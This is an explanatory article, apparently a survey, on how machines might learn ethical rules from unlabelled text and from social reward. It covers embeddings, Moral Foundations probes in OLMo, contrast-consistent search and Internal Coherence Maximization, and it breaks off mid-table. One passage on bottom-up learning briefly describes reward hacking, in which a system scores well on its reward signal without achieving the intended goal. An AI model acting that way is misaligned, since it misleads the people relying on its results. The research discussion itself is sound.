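# Learning ethical rules without labels and through social reward

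## The idea, its origins and the terms it needs

Machine ethics is the study of how computers and robots might come to behave in ways that people find morally acceptable. The two familiar methods are to program moral rules into a system and to train it on cases that people have already marked right or wrong. In a less familiar approach, the machine works out how moral rules fit together from ordinary material that nobody has marked, and the approval and disapproval of those around it shape what it does. The two parts of this approach come mostly from different researchers working on different problems, and keeping them apart requires some vocabulary.

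Nearly everyone knows that people keep quiet in a library. Suppose a library buys a robot to carry books from the stacks to readers' desks. A programmer could make it quiet by instructing it to keep its loudspeaker off in the reading room. Or the developers could collect a few thousand descriptions of conduct in libraries, ask people to mark each one "fine" or "wrong", and train the robot to reproduce the marks. They could instead train it on unmarked novels, visitor guides and letters of complaint, in which libraries are often mentioned near whispering and apologies. Or they could let it talk at full volume and learn from readers' glares to be quiet.

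These methods fail in different ways. The programmed robot stays silent during a fire unless the programmer thought of fires. The robot trained on marked cases depends on the people who marked them. A robot that has learned from a thousand novels may have plenty of information about library manners but no reason to act on it. The robot that learns from glares has to disturb people first, and it learns only what those readers mind.

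### Norms, ethical rules and labels

A norm here means a group's shared classification of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, upheld by the group's reactions. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) emphasize the reactions in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, describing social norms as "collective patterns of sanctioning". A sanction is any act by which others show disapproval, such as a fine or a glare, whether or not it causes the offender material loss.

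An ethical rule is a statement of what one ought or ought not to do, whether or not any group enforces it. "Do not disturb people who are trying to concentrate" could be a sound rule even in a library where everyone shouts. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) find a similar ambiguity in the word "values", which can mean what people happen to prefer or principles one could reasonably defend, and they add that we come to know the two in different ways. A machine that has learned what a community punishes has learned that community's norms, but we need a further argument to say that it has learned any ethics.

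The marks "fine" and "wrong" in the library example are labels, which are answers that people attach to training examples. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without labels. Structure discovery here means using unsupervised learning to find how items relate, such as which rules belong together or conflict.

Much of this work on text relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, so that related texts tend to lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose a model represents "keep your voice down in the reading room" as (0.9, 0.1), "mute your phone at the cinema" as (0.8, 0.2) and "return your books on time" as (0.1, 0.9). The two rules about noise are about 0.14 apart, while the rule about returning books is about 1.13 from the reading-room rule, although both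 concern libraries. The model places the noise rules close together without anyone having labelled them as being about noise. However, the distances don't show which rule should take priority when two conflict.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning works from consequences. The learner, or agent, acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, use the standard mathematical frame for this, the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

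- a set of states, each describing the situation fully enough that the agent needs no earlier history to decide;
- a set of actions;
- transitions, meaning the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state;
- rewards;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on.

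The library robot can be modeled as a very small process of this kind, with two states for the reading room, calm and irritated. In a calm room, the robot can announce a delivery aloud, which gets the reader's attention at once and earns 5, or show a message on its screen, which readers sometimes miss and which earns 3. The screen leaves the room calm, but speaking irritates it half the time. In an irritated room, the robot stands idle for one turn and receives −4, and then the room becomes calm again. Let γ be 0.9.

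A robot that always uses the screen collects 3 every turn, so the value V of its policy satisfies V = 3 + 0.9V, which gives V = 30. For a robot that always speaks, write C for the value of a calm room and I for the value of an irritated one. Then

C = 5 + 0.9(0.5C + 0.5I) and I = −4 + 0.9C,

which gives C ≈ 22. The screen is the better policy. If the glares count for nothing, so that the −4 becomes 0 and the robot merely loses a turn, C rises to about 34.5 and speaking wins. The discount factor matters as well, because the glare arrives a turn after the announcement. With the −4 in place but γ below about 0.57, the robot does better by speaking, since it gives too little weight to what comes next.

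The 5 and the 3 are rewards for the task. The −4 is a social reward, one that comes from another agent's approval or disapproval. (A negative number still counts as a reward in this vocabulary.) In the example, only the social reward keeps the robot quiet. Someone had to build the robot to detect a glare and turn it into a number, and had to decide that a glare should count nearly as much as a successful delivery.

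A real learner also starts without the probabilities and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a common method that Tennant and colleagues describe, the agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random in case its estimates are wrong, so the library robot would occasionally make an announcement at full volume.

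Social rewards and labels are both judgments of conduct. A label attaches an answer to an example, which may not involve anything the learner did. A social reward follows the learner's own act, may change what happens next, and need not include the right answer. The robot can infer from the glare that something was wrong with speaking, but not whether the problem was the volume, the timing or the presence of a robot.

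### Top-down rules and bottom-up learning

Machine ethicists call an approach top-down if designers state the moral principles in advance and bottom-up if the system learns them from data or experience. Kim and colleagues trace the terms to work by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser in 2000 and to later papers by Allen, Wendell Wallach and others.

Top-down design is attractive because people can read the rules and check the machine against them. But no one has managed to define words like "harm" for a machine that could face any situation. Rules can also contradict each other. Tennant and colleagues describe the robot in Isaac Asimov's fiction whose laws conflict, so that it abandons its errand and leaves its human colleagues in danger. Ranking the rules would settle such cases, but people disagree about the ranking too.

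Bottom-up learning works better for preferences that nobody can put into words. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a language model's answers and developers use the rankings to adjust the model. Developers have used this method to make models less toxic without first defining toxicity for every possible sentence. The rankings fall somewhere between labels and social reward, because they are judgments of the model's own output but raters supply them on request, as a job. Bottom-up learning is flexible, but it needs a lot of experience and offers no guarantee about what the system has learned. It is also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the reward signal without achieving what the signal was meant to measure.

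Alcaraz (2026), in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, draws the line in much the same place, describing bottom-up methods as those that either analyse large quantities of unstructured data or learn by trial and error. These two methods are very different, and a system could find patterns in unlabelled text without being able to change its conduct after a scolding, or the reverse. Both Alcaraz and Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids that combine explicit principles with learning, which is a separate proposal from combining the two kinds of bottom-up learning.

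### Proposals for a machine that grows up

The idea of teaching a machine by approval is older than machine ethics. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how anyone would write a program that could pass for an adult human in conversation. He estimated that sixty programmers might manage it in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He suggested writing a much simpler program, one for a child's mind, and then educating it, partly through punishment and reward signals that did not require the machine to have feelings. Whatever the machine did shortly before a punishment signal should become less likely to recur, and whatever it did before a reward signal more likely.

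Turing wrote that he had taught one such machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as really successful. He also saw that if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals. A rulebook with twenty yes-or-no clauses has 2²⁰ possible versions, so a pupil that starts with no idea which one is in force needs at least twenty yes-or-no signals to find out. Turing gave the example of a child who can learn a poem only by guessing the text, receives a blow for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. He proposed adding a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher would send orders in a symbolic language, and using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey them. He was writing about intelligence in general and did not discuss ethics,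 but his proposal already separates a channel for content from a channel for motive.

The idea of robots that gradually learn good conduct became a research programme much later. *From social interaction to ethical AI* (Rolf, Crook and Steil, 2018), a paper for a developmental robotics conference in Tokyo, sets out a research plan for robots that learn socially acceptable behaviour. Developmental roboticists build machines that acquire skills in stages, roughly as infants do, and the paper applies this approach to manners and morals. The plan aims for conduct that the people around the robot accept, which is a more modest goal than finding the right answer to every moral dilemma, and easier to observe.

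In the same month, EthicsNet announced the winners of *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, a public competition on nearly the same question. It offered up to $10,000 for ideas about a dataset of prosocial behaviour. The organisers had in mind ImageNet, the image collection that did much to advance machine vision, and wanted examples good enough to bring a machine to the level of "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog". On 2 September 2018 EthicsNet gave first place to G Gordon Worley, whose entry advised against building a dataset of the usual kind.

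Worley reasoned that people and animals pick up norms while doing other things, by acting and seeing how others respond, so EthicsNet should build a setting where a machine could learn the same way. A digital assistant like Siri or Alexa would do its ordinary work, and its user would have an easy way to signal approval or say what it should have done instead. Feedback would start crude and grow subtler as the assistant's picture of the world became more complex, just as parents first tell a child never to hit anyone and explain self-defence later. Users from different cultures would send conflicting signals, and Worley left open how to reconcile them. The entry also assumed a machine already motivated to discover norms, and treated how to create that motivation, roughly half the problem, as outside its scope.

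A longer argument, for a "socialisation approach", appeared in 2023. Socialisation here means the shaping of an agent's conduct by sustained social feedback. The designer must make the machine recognise signs of approval and disapproval, mostly non-verbal ones such as tone of voice, posture and facial expression, and make its decisions depend on them. To link decisions to these signs, developers would use feedback from users to derive a "social error function", the difference between the action people desired and the action the machine performed, and train the machine to reduce it. When nobody is watching, the machine would weigh its actions against the likely reaction of an imagined audience. The proposal acknowledges that a machine built to conform will conform to bad norms as readily as to good ones.

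A glare shows the robot that people did not want it to speak, but not what they wanted instead, so that side of the social error function's subtraction has to come from somewhere else. In the library, the robot can try the few alternatives in turn, but in a hospital or a family quarrel it would need some prior understanding of what people expect.

None of these proposals was a tested system for learning ethics. The nearest things to experiments were small and addressed parts of the problem. Turing's machine learned a few unspecified things. Anja Austermann and Seiji Yamada, whose work the 2023 proposal draws on, taught a robot to interpret its users' feedback. The robot grouped similar speech, intonation and touch into clusters, then learned by conditioning which clusters meant approval. This combined unsupervised grouping with social feedback, but the robot grouped the feedback itself and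 learned nothing about how one rule of conduct relates to another.

### Two halves that developed apart

We found no published proposal in which a machine first learns how moral rules relate to one another from unlabelled material and then learns to follow them through social reward, though some proposals come close.

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, by the philosopher Peter Railton (2020), comes closest in spirit to this idea. Railton notes that language systems learn a good deal of grammar from exposure to text, without grammar lessons. He asks whether similar general-purpose learning could extract the ethically relevant structure of situations from observing how people deal with one another. His classroom polls suggest what such structure might look like. About three quarters of his students would not push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that is about to kill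 five workers. Most would not beckon a man onto the track to stop it either. Yet 70 to 90 per cent would wave the five workers off the track, even though another man will misread the wave, step onto the track and die.

Railton asked the students how far they would trust a roommate who had done each of these things. Their answers for beckoning were similar to those for pushing, and their answers for waving were similar to those for the familiar case of switching the trolley to a sidetrack. The students seem to have sorted the acts by what each reveals about the person who does it. The polls were informal, and Railton calls them only suggestive. He wants artificial systems to "grow up socially" as well, but the learning he describes is driven by prediction, curiosity and an initial readiness to trust, not by approval. He claims no expertise in how to build it.

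Alcaraz has built more of the necessary components. Artificial advisors, which represent the views of different stakeholders, debate whether a norm applies in the current situation, and their conclusion guides a reinforcement learner. A separate algorithm extracts the reasons used in the debate, including reasons that suspend a norm and reasons that bring it back into force. The design therefore combines knowledge of how rules relate with a learner that acts on it. But Alcaraz evaluates the extraction algorithm by comparing its accuracy with that of a standard classifier, which requires labelled data. The guidance also comes from a reasoning engine, whereas the socialisation proposals would use people's reactions.

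*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes another design, in which the agent has a ranked set of rules and a "moral judge" steps in when it violates an obligation. Suppose the library robot ranks silence above warning people and says nothing during a fire. The judge names the duty it neglected and the fact that gave rise to that duty, and the robot reverses the ranking. From then on, it follows the correction in its reasoning wherever the same morally relevant facts hold. Such a correction gives the robot far more information than a glare would, and is close to a label in the sense used above, because it supplies the answer along with the disapproval.

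Stories are another possible source. According to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), the computer scientist Mark Riedl presented "reinforcement learning from stories" at a workshop in August 2017 and said the next challenge was how robots could learn the rules of society. His approach uses stories in place of a community's reactions.

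Otherwise the two lines of research have developed separately. Norm learning, the inference of a group's norms from records of its behaviour, is a speciality within the study of multi-agent systems. Its methods range from association rule mining (a search for events that regularly occur together) to Bayesian inference. According to *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020), most of that work is limited to simulated societies, and several of the studies that used real documents chose ones that state their norms openly, such as business contracts full of "must" and "must not". A norm-learning program can report that a norm exists without having any tendency to obey it. Research on social reward produces agents whose conduct changes under approval and punishment, but it often provides little information about what else those agents could infer from the norm they have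 learned.

If someone does combine the two halves, structure discovery has to supply knowledge of how rules relate, such as that the bans on talking and on ringing phones protect the same readers, and that a fire overrides both. Social reward has to supply a motive, some feature of the robot's policy that makes the readers' displeasure count against speaking. Without that motive, the robot could use its knowledge to predict every glare and still talk. If it had only the motive, it would have to discover each exception by offending somebody, learning at the rate Turing described, one signal at a time.

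## Finding how moral rules relate from text alone

Moral rules can relate in several ways, some much easier to find in text than others. Two rules can be similar, like "keep your voice down in the reading room" and "silence your phone in the reading room". They can belong to the same family, such as the rules that protect readers' concentration. One rule can imply another. For example, a ban on all noise implies a ban on whistling, but not the reverse. A circumstance can create an exception to a rule, as a fire does to the rule of silence. One rule can also take priority over another when nobody can obey both.

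The standard tools for finding structure in unlabelled text measure similarity and use it to sort things into groups. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two rules implies the other or takes priority. Comparing rules with each other can also miss exceptions, which involve a circumstance as well as a rule.

### From sentences to a map

To turn a sentence into an embedding, a program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A language model then passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens around it. After a few layers, "kill" has different numbers in "kill time" and "kill people". Averaging the tokens' lists gives a single list for the whole sentence, which is its embedding, though some researchers use the last token's list instead.

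The model learns its settings by predicting missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of text. Phrases that appear in similar contexts lead to similar predictions, so the model tends to give them similar numbers.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two embeddings point and ignores their lengths. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

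where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It equals 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposites. With the invented embeddings from the library example, the two noise rules have a cosine of 0.99, while the reading-room rule and the rule about returning books have one of 0.22.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The three library rules happen to lie on a single line, so the first component captures all their variation. The noise rules are at 0.42 and 0.28 along it, and the rule about returning books is at −0.71. With real embeddings, the first component captures only part of the variation, and a researcher has to work out what, if anything, it represents.

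Hierarchical clustering builds a tree by starting with each rule in its own group and repeatedly merging the two closest groups until one remains. In k-means, a common alternative, the researcher must choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until little changes.

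Here is an invented similarity table for four rules: keep your voice down in the reading room, silence your phone in the reading room, warn people of danger, and greet people you know.

| | Voice | Phone | Warn | Greet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Phone | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Warn | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Greet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Hierarchical clustering first merges the voice and phone rules, at a similarity of 0.80, and then the rules about warning and greeting, at 0.40. The two pairs join last, at their average similarity of 0.25. The tree is sensible, with one branch for keeping quiet and another for speaking to people.

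Now suppose a fire breaks out. The rule about voices conflicts with the rule about warning people, and the warning should take priority. But the rule about voices should take priority over the rule about greeting people when a reader spots an old friend across the room. Both pairs of rules have a similarity of 0.30, so the table can't distinguish the two conflicts. No entry could show which rule takes priority, because each entry is the same in either direction.

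Better embeddings wouldn't fix this, because the limit comes from cosine similarity itself. A model trained on enough novels has probably learned that people shout when there is a fire, but extracting that knowledge takes a different method. One could ask the model for moral judgments and check whether they are consistent, or look at what people do, and what they punish, when rules conflict.

Natural language inference models do have a direction built in, because they score how far one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) used Reddit comments as premises and sentences such as "This text conveys the moral values of care" as hypotheses, and accepted a value if its score reached 0.50. They call the method unsupervised because it needs no moral labels, but the model had learned implication from sentence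 pairs that people had labelled. They used it to link comments to values, and linking rules to other rules would be a further step.

### A single moral direction

The early studies looked for something simpler than a family tree, namely a scale running from things one should do to things one shouldn't. In 2019 Sophie Jentzsch and colleagues built the Moral Choice Machine, which Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) describe and extend in *BERT has a Moral Compass*. The program puts an action into a question such as "Should I kill time?" and computes

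cos(question, "yes" answer) − cos(question, "no" answer).

The machine averages the result over ten question-and-answer templates. A positive score marks a "do" and a negative score a "don't". It rated killing time as fine and killing living beings as objectionable.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, replaced the answers with a direction in the embedding space. They used a version of the language model BERT to embed questions about selected verbs, such as steal, lie, love and help, then ran a principal component analysis on the embeddings. They called the first component, which captured 25.64% of the variation, the moral direction, and scored any new phrase by how far along it the phrase's embedding lay.

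To test the scores, the researchers asked people yes-or-no questions about the same actions. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 online participants, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a separate test with 966 pairs of statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, the direction identified the more acceptable one 84% of the time, so it captures some of the context that makes an innocent act bad. It also made some odd mistakes, such as scoring "eating meat" at −0.6, about the same as stealing, although the students were evenly divided about it and the online participants mostly approved.

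Much of the contrast between good and bad came from the researchers' choice of verbs, which they took from earlier lists of strongly positive and strongly negative actions. When they tried random verbs instead, the first component captured only about 15% of the variation, and its correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. Nobody had labelled the phrases that were then scored along this direction. The method also produces a rating for each action. Lying and stealing get similar ratings because both are bad, but we learn little from this about how a rule against one bears on a rule against the other.

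*Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) studied the shape of GPT-3.5's sentence embeddings with a method from topology. Fitz built a fairness axis from five pairs of opposed sentences, such as "it was beneficial" and "it was harmful", by adding the embedding of the first sentence in each pair and subtracting that of the second. The method divides this axis into overlapping sections, clusters the sentences in each section by their full embeddings, and links clusters that share sentences. Fair sentences were in one part of the resulting network and unfair ones in another. But Fitz chose the axis by hand and sorted the sentences along it before clustering them, so the network was bound to reflect the axis to some extent.

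### Moral Foundations Theory as a benchmark

Describing how moral rules relate in more detail takes more than one axis, and researchers usually take theirs from Moral Foundations Theory. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists proposed that people's moral judgments draw on a few innate concerns. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which some studies call purity), and liberty was added later. Each has an opposite, such as harm for care and betrayal for loyalty. The theory classes care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together.

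Psychologists disagree about the moral foundations. One rival theory reduces moral judgment to perceived harm, and another identifies seven kinds of cooperation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the two-group pattern doesn't hold across cultures. Because the foundations may be wrong, a program that fails to rediscover them may still have found moral structure. They are still useful for comparison because many existing texts are labeled with them.

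In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) directly tested whether labels are necessary. They trained embeddings on about 35,000 tweets that annotators had marked with moral foundations. They used contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. In the unlabelled version, a tweet's match was the same tweet with slight random noise. In the labelled version, it was another tweet with the same moral labels. Plots of the embeddings showed clear clusters for the labelled version and none for the unlabelled one.

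They also sorted the words of a moral dictionary into ten clusters and measured purity, the share of words that land in a cluster where their own category is the most common. The labelled version scored 0.71 and the unlabelled version 0.45. An off-the-shelf model that was not trained on the moral tweets scored 0.56, which is better than the unlabelled version.

Even the labelled map partly reflected the topics of the tweets. Care and purity were close together, apparently because "god" was common in tweets of both kinds, especially those about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion tweets shared the words "Obama" and "protest". A robot that used this map to group moral rules might put care and purity together mainly because of tweets about one hurricane.

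### Six directions in OLMo

The models in those studies are now old and small. In August 2026 Reblitz-Richardson published *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, a study of the OLMo family of open models from the research institute Ai2. The study ran its main experiments on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and checked the results on two larger models, one with 7.3 billion parameters and one with a different architecture.

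The study used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of the six foundations. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the candidate sentences from handwritten examples, and automatic checks filtered them.

For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in a sentence's embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as moral if the total is high enough. The weights are also a list of 2,048 numbers, so they mark a direction in the same space as the embeddings. Roughly, this direction leads from neutral sentences to sentences about, for example, betrayal. All six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though on very small test sets.

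The cosines between the six directions would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it kept six unrelated categories. The average was about 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson calls this integration, meaning that the foundations are distinct but share a component. The same procedure gave an average of only 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality.

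The average cosine depends heavily on how the neutral sentences are chosen. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53, because all the probes picked up the same contrast with the pool. The 0.26 came from separately matched sentences, which avoid this problem. But moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the control that would show whether the shared component is moral or merely emotional.

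The six directions also span five "effective dimensions", meaning that it takes five principal components to capture 90% of their variation. Five is the maximum for six directions under this method, and six random directions also score five, so the figure only rules out a single moral detector.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the theory's two groups. In a representative middle layer, the published cosines average 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them. But the formal test of the grouping was very weak. Six foundations can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the theory's split had been the best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the test could have missed a small effect. The directions are also somewhat uncertain, particularly in the early layers, because there were only 32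 training pairs per foundation.

The study then turned to conflicts between foundations, which might reveal priorities among them. Claude wrote 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each type of dilemma and measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane defined by the dilemma's two foundations. The average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes defined by foundations not involved in the dilemma. The two foundations in a dilemma contributed almost equally, at 48.6% and 51.4%.

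Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself, before any resolution. That may be right, but the even balance is weak evidence for it, because the probes learned to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, a task that didn't require them to favour either side. Most of the remaining 88% may have little to do with morality, since the dilemmas are short stories and the original sentences are plain statements. The results show that the model's representation of a conflict contains traces of both rules, but they don't show which rule the nurse should follow.

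### What the labels contributed

The probes in the OLMo study depend on labels, because someone had to specify which sentences were about care and which about loyalty. They show that a person who already has the six categories can find them in the model. Only one of the study's experiments addresses whether a learner without the categories would arrive at them.

In that experiment, Reblitz-Richardson clustered the 7.3-billion-parameter model's embeddings of the moral sentences without using the foundation labels. Reblitz-Richardson then compared the clusters with the foundations using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for an exact match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The best layer scored 0.032, and the clusters were poorly separated. The test was favourable in one respect, because every sentence had been selected in advance for its moral content, whereas a learner reading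 novels would first have to find the moral sentences.

Together with the result from Park and colleagues, this suggests that the foundations are present in language models but that other differences between sentences are larger. A clustering program finds whichever differences are largest.

Yu and colleagues examined 14 models from four families, with up to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral foundations, they used labelled scenarios to derive a direction in a model's internal activity, then measured how far apart labelled Reddit posts lay along it. The foundations were distinguishable from non-moral text even in models that had only learned to predict text, though the separation was modest (0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations). Adding a foundation's direction to a model's internal activity also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way.

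They didn't reproduce the theory's two groups either. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity was separate from the rest in 12. This partly conflicts with the OLMo study, where sanctity was paired most often with care. The studies used different models, texts and measures of distance, any of which could explain the disagreement. But if the groupings change with the method, a designer should be reluctant to base a robot's conduct on any one of them.

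Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which come closer to actually discovering structure. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a very large set, about 131,000 in some cases. Some of these features were more specific than the foundations. Within care, for example, one responded to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. The researchers found them by picking the features closest to their label-based directions. GPT-5.1 then described each feature from texts that activated it strongly, and people checked the descriptions. The features were therefore learned without labels, but they were identified as moral and named afterwards.

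### Clustering values and principles

Another approach is to have a language model list the values or principles it finds in a collection of text, then cluster them. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Values in the Wild* (2025), using conversations between users and the company's assistant, Claude. From a sample of 700,000 conversations, they kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values the assistant had expressed in each, which produced 3,307 different values, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety". The researchers embedded these and used k-means to sort them into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. A model proposed names for the clusters and people edited them. The five broadest clusters are practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

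The program started without a list of values, and the result looks quite unlike Moral Foundations Theory. More than half of the values expressed were practical or epistemic, such as clarity and thoroughness, as one would expect from an assistant that people use mainly for work. But the model that extracted the values already had names for values, and the conversations came from an assistant whose training had shaped its values. The study is good evidence of how Claude behaved in one week of February 2025, but weaker evidence of how moral rules relate in general.

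Huang and colleagues have some evidence about priority from an analysis separate from the clusters, in which Claude classified how the assistant responded to values that users expressed. The assistant strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, and it tended to respond to "deception" with "honesty", for instance. In such cases two values conflict and one prevails, which similarity scores could not have revealed.

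Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from choices too. Their data are pairs of answers from which a person or a model has picked the better one, and they look for a short list of written principles that would explain the picks. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
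2. The program embeds the principles and groups similar ones with k-means.
3. It keeps one principle from each cluster, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often the principle agrees with the original choice.
5. The program discards principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

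Only the second step is unsupervised. The fourth step relies on the choices, which are labels. In one test, the researchers reversed every choice in a standard dataset, so that the worse answer counted as better. With principles extracted from 65 of the reversed pairs, GPT-4o's answers matched about 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs, compared with 27% without the principles. The method therefore recovers whatever standard the choices reflect, even one that favors worse answers. Findeis and colleagues also note that different lists of principles can explain the same choices.

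*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many of the suggested principles were far too specific. One was that the judge should prefer the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. This is a problem for the clustering step, because if the program happens to draw such a principle from a cluster, better ones in that cluster may never be tested.

The final ranking orders principles by how many pairs they get right minus how many they get wrong, not by which should take priority when they conflict. Suppose there are 100 pairs. A principle of politeness applies to all of them and is right 60 times and wrong 40 times, for a score of 20. A principle of safety applies to only 15 pairs and is right every time, for a score of 15. Politeness ranks higher, even though safety is right whenever the two disagree. Exceptions do even worse, because by default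 the program drops any principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs. This is meant to remove oddities like the one about hot sauce, but it would also remove the library's rule about fires, which almost never applies but matters more than all the others when it does.

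## Letting a model label moral cases by their coherence

A list of verdicts can record the library's exception about fires, which a table of similarities can't. The list can mark shouting in the reading room as wrong, and shouting there because of smoke as fine. A language model could therefore label thousands of cases, and we could keep the set of labels that fits together best, without asking anyone for the answers. But a set of labels can fit together well and still be wrong, a problem researchers first ran into with factual questions.

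### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks inside a model for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The method writes each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activity for both versions. A linear probe, similar to those in the OLMo study, turns each record into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Nobody gives the probe the right answers. Training reduces this quantity instead, added up over all the questions:

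(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this pattern and that few other features in a model do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have it too. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an odd number of letters, and the reverse for the rest, gets a perfect total of zero. The proof shows that the formula gives truth no advantage over such properties, but it doesn't show that training will find such a probe.

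In practice, the probes tended to learn whichever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the 50 probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic test, each prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes detected Alice's opinion.

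Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar trouble. Representing what different political groups and cultures believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each group's beliefs can be internally consistent. This matters even more for ethics than for film reviews, because a strict sect may well have a more consistent moral outlook than anyone else.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

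Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a further requirement, that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels claims as true or false and scores a set of labelled claims D by

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P(D), the program hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds the results. I(D) counts contradictions, and α, usually 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

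Here is an invented example with three claims:

- A: It is fine to take phone calls in the reading room.
- B: It is wrong to take phone calls in the reading room.
- C: It is wrong to play music aloud in the reading room.

Exactly one of A and B must be true.

| A | B | C | Probability of each label, given the other two | α · P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | −10.4 | 0 | −10.4 |
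| False | False | False | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 | −9.3 | 2 | −11.3 |
| False | True | False | 0.90, 0.06, 0.10 | −261.1 | 0 | −261.1 |

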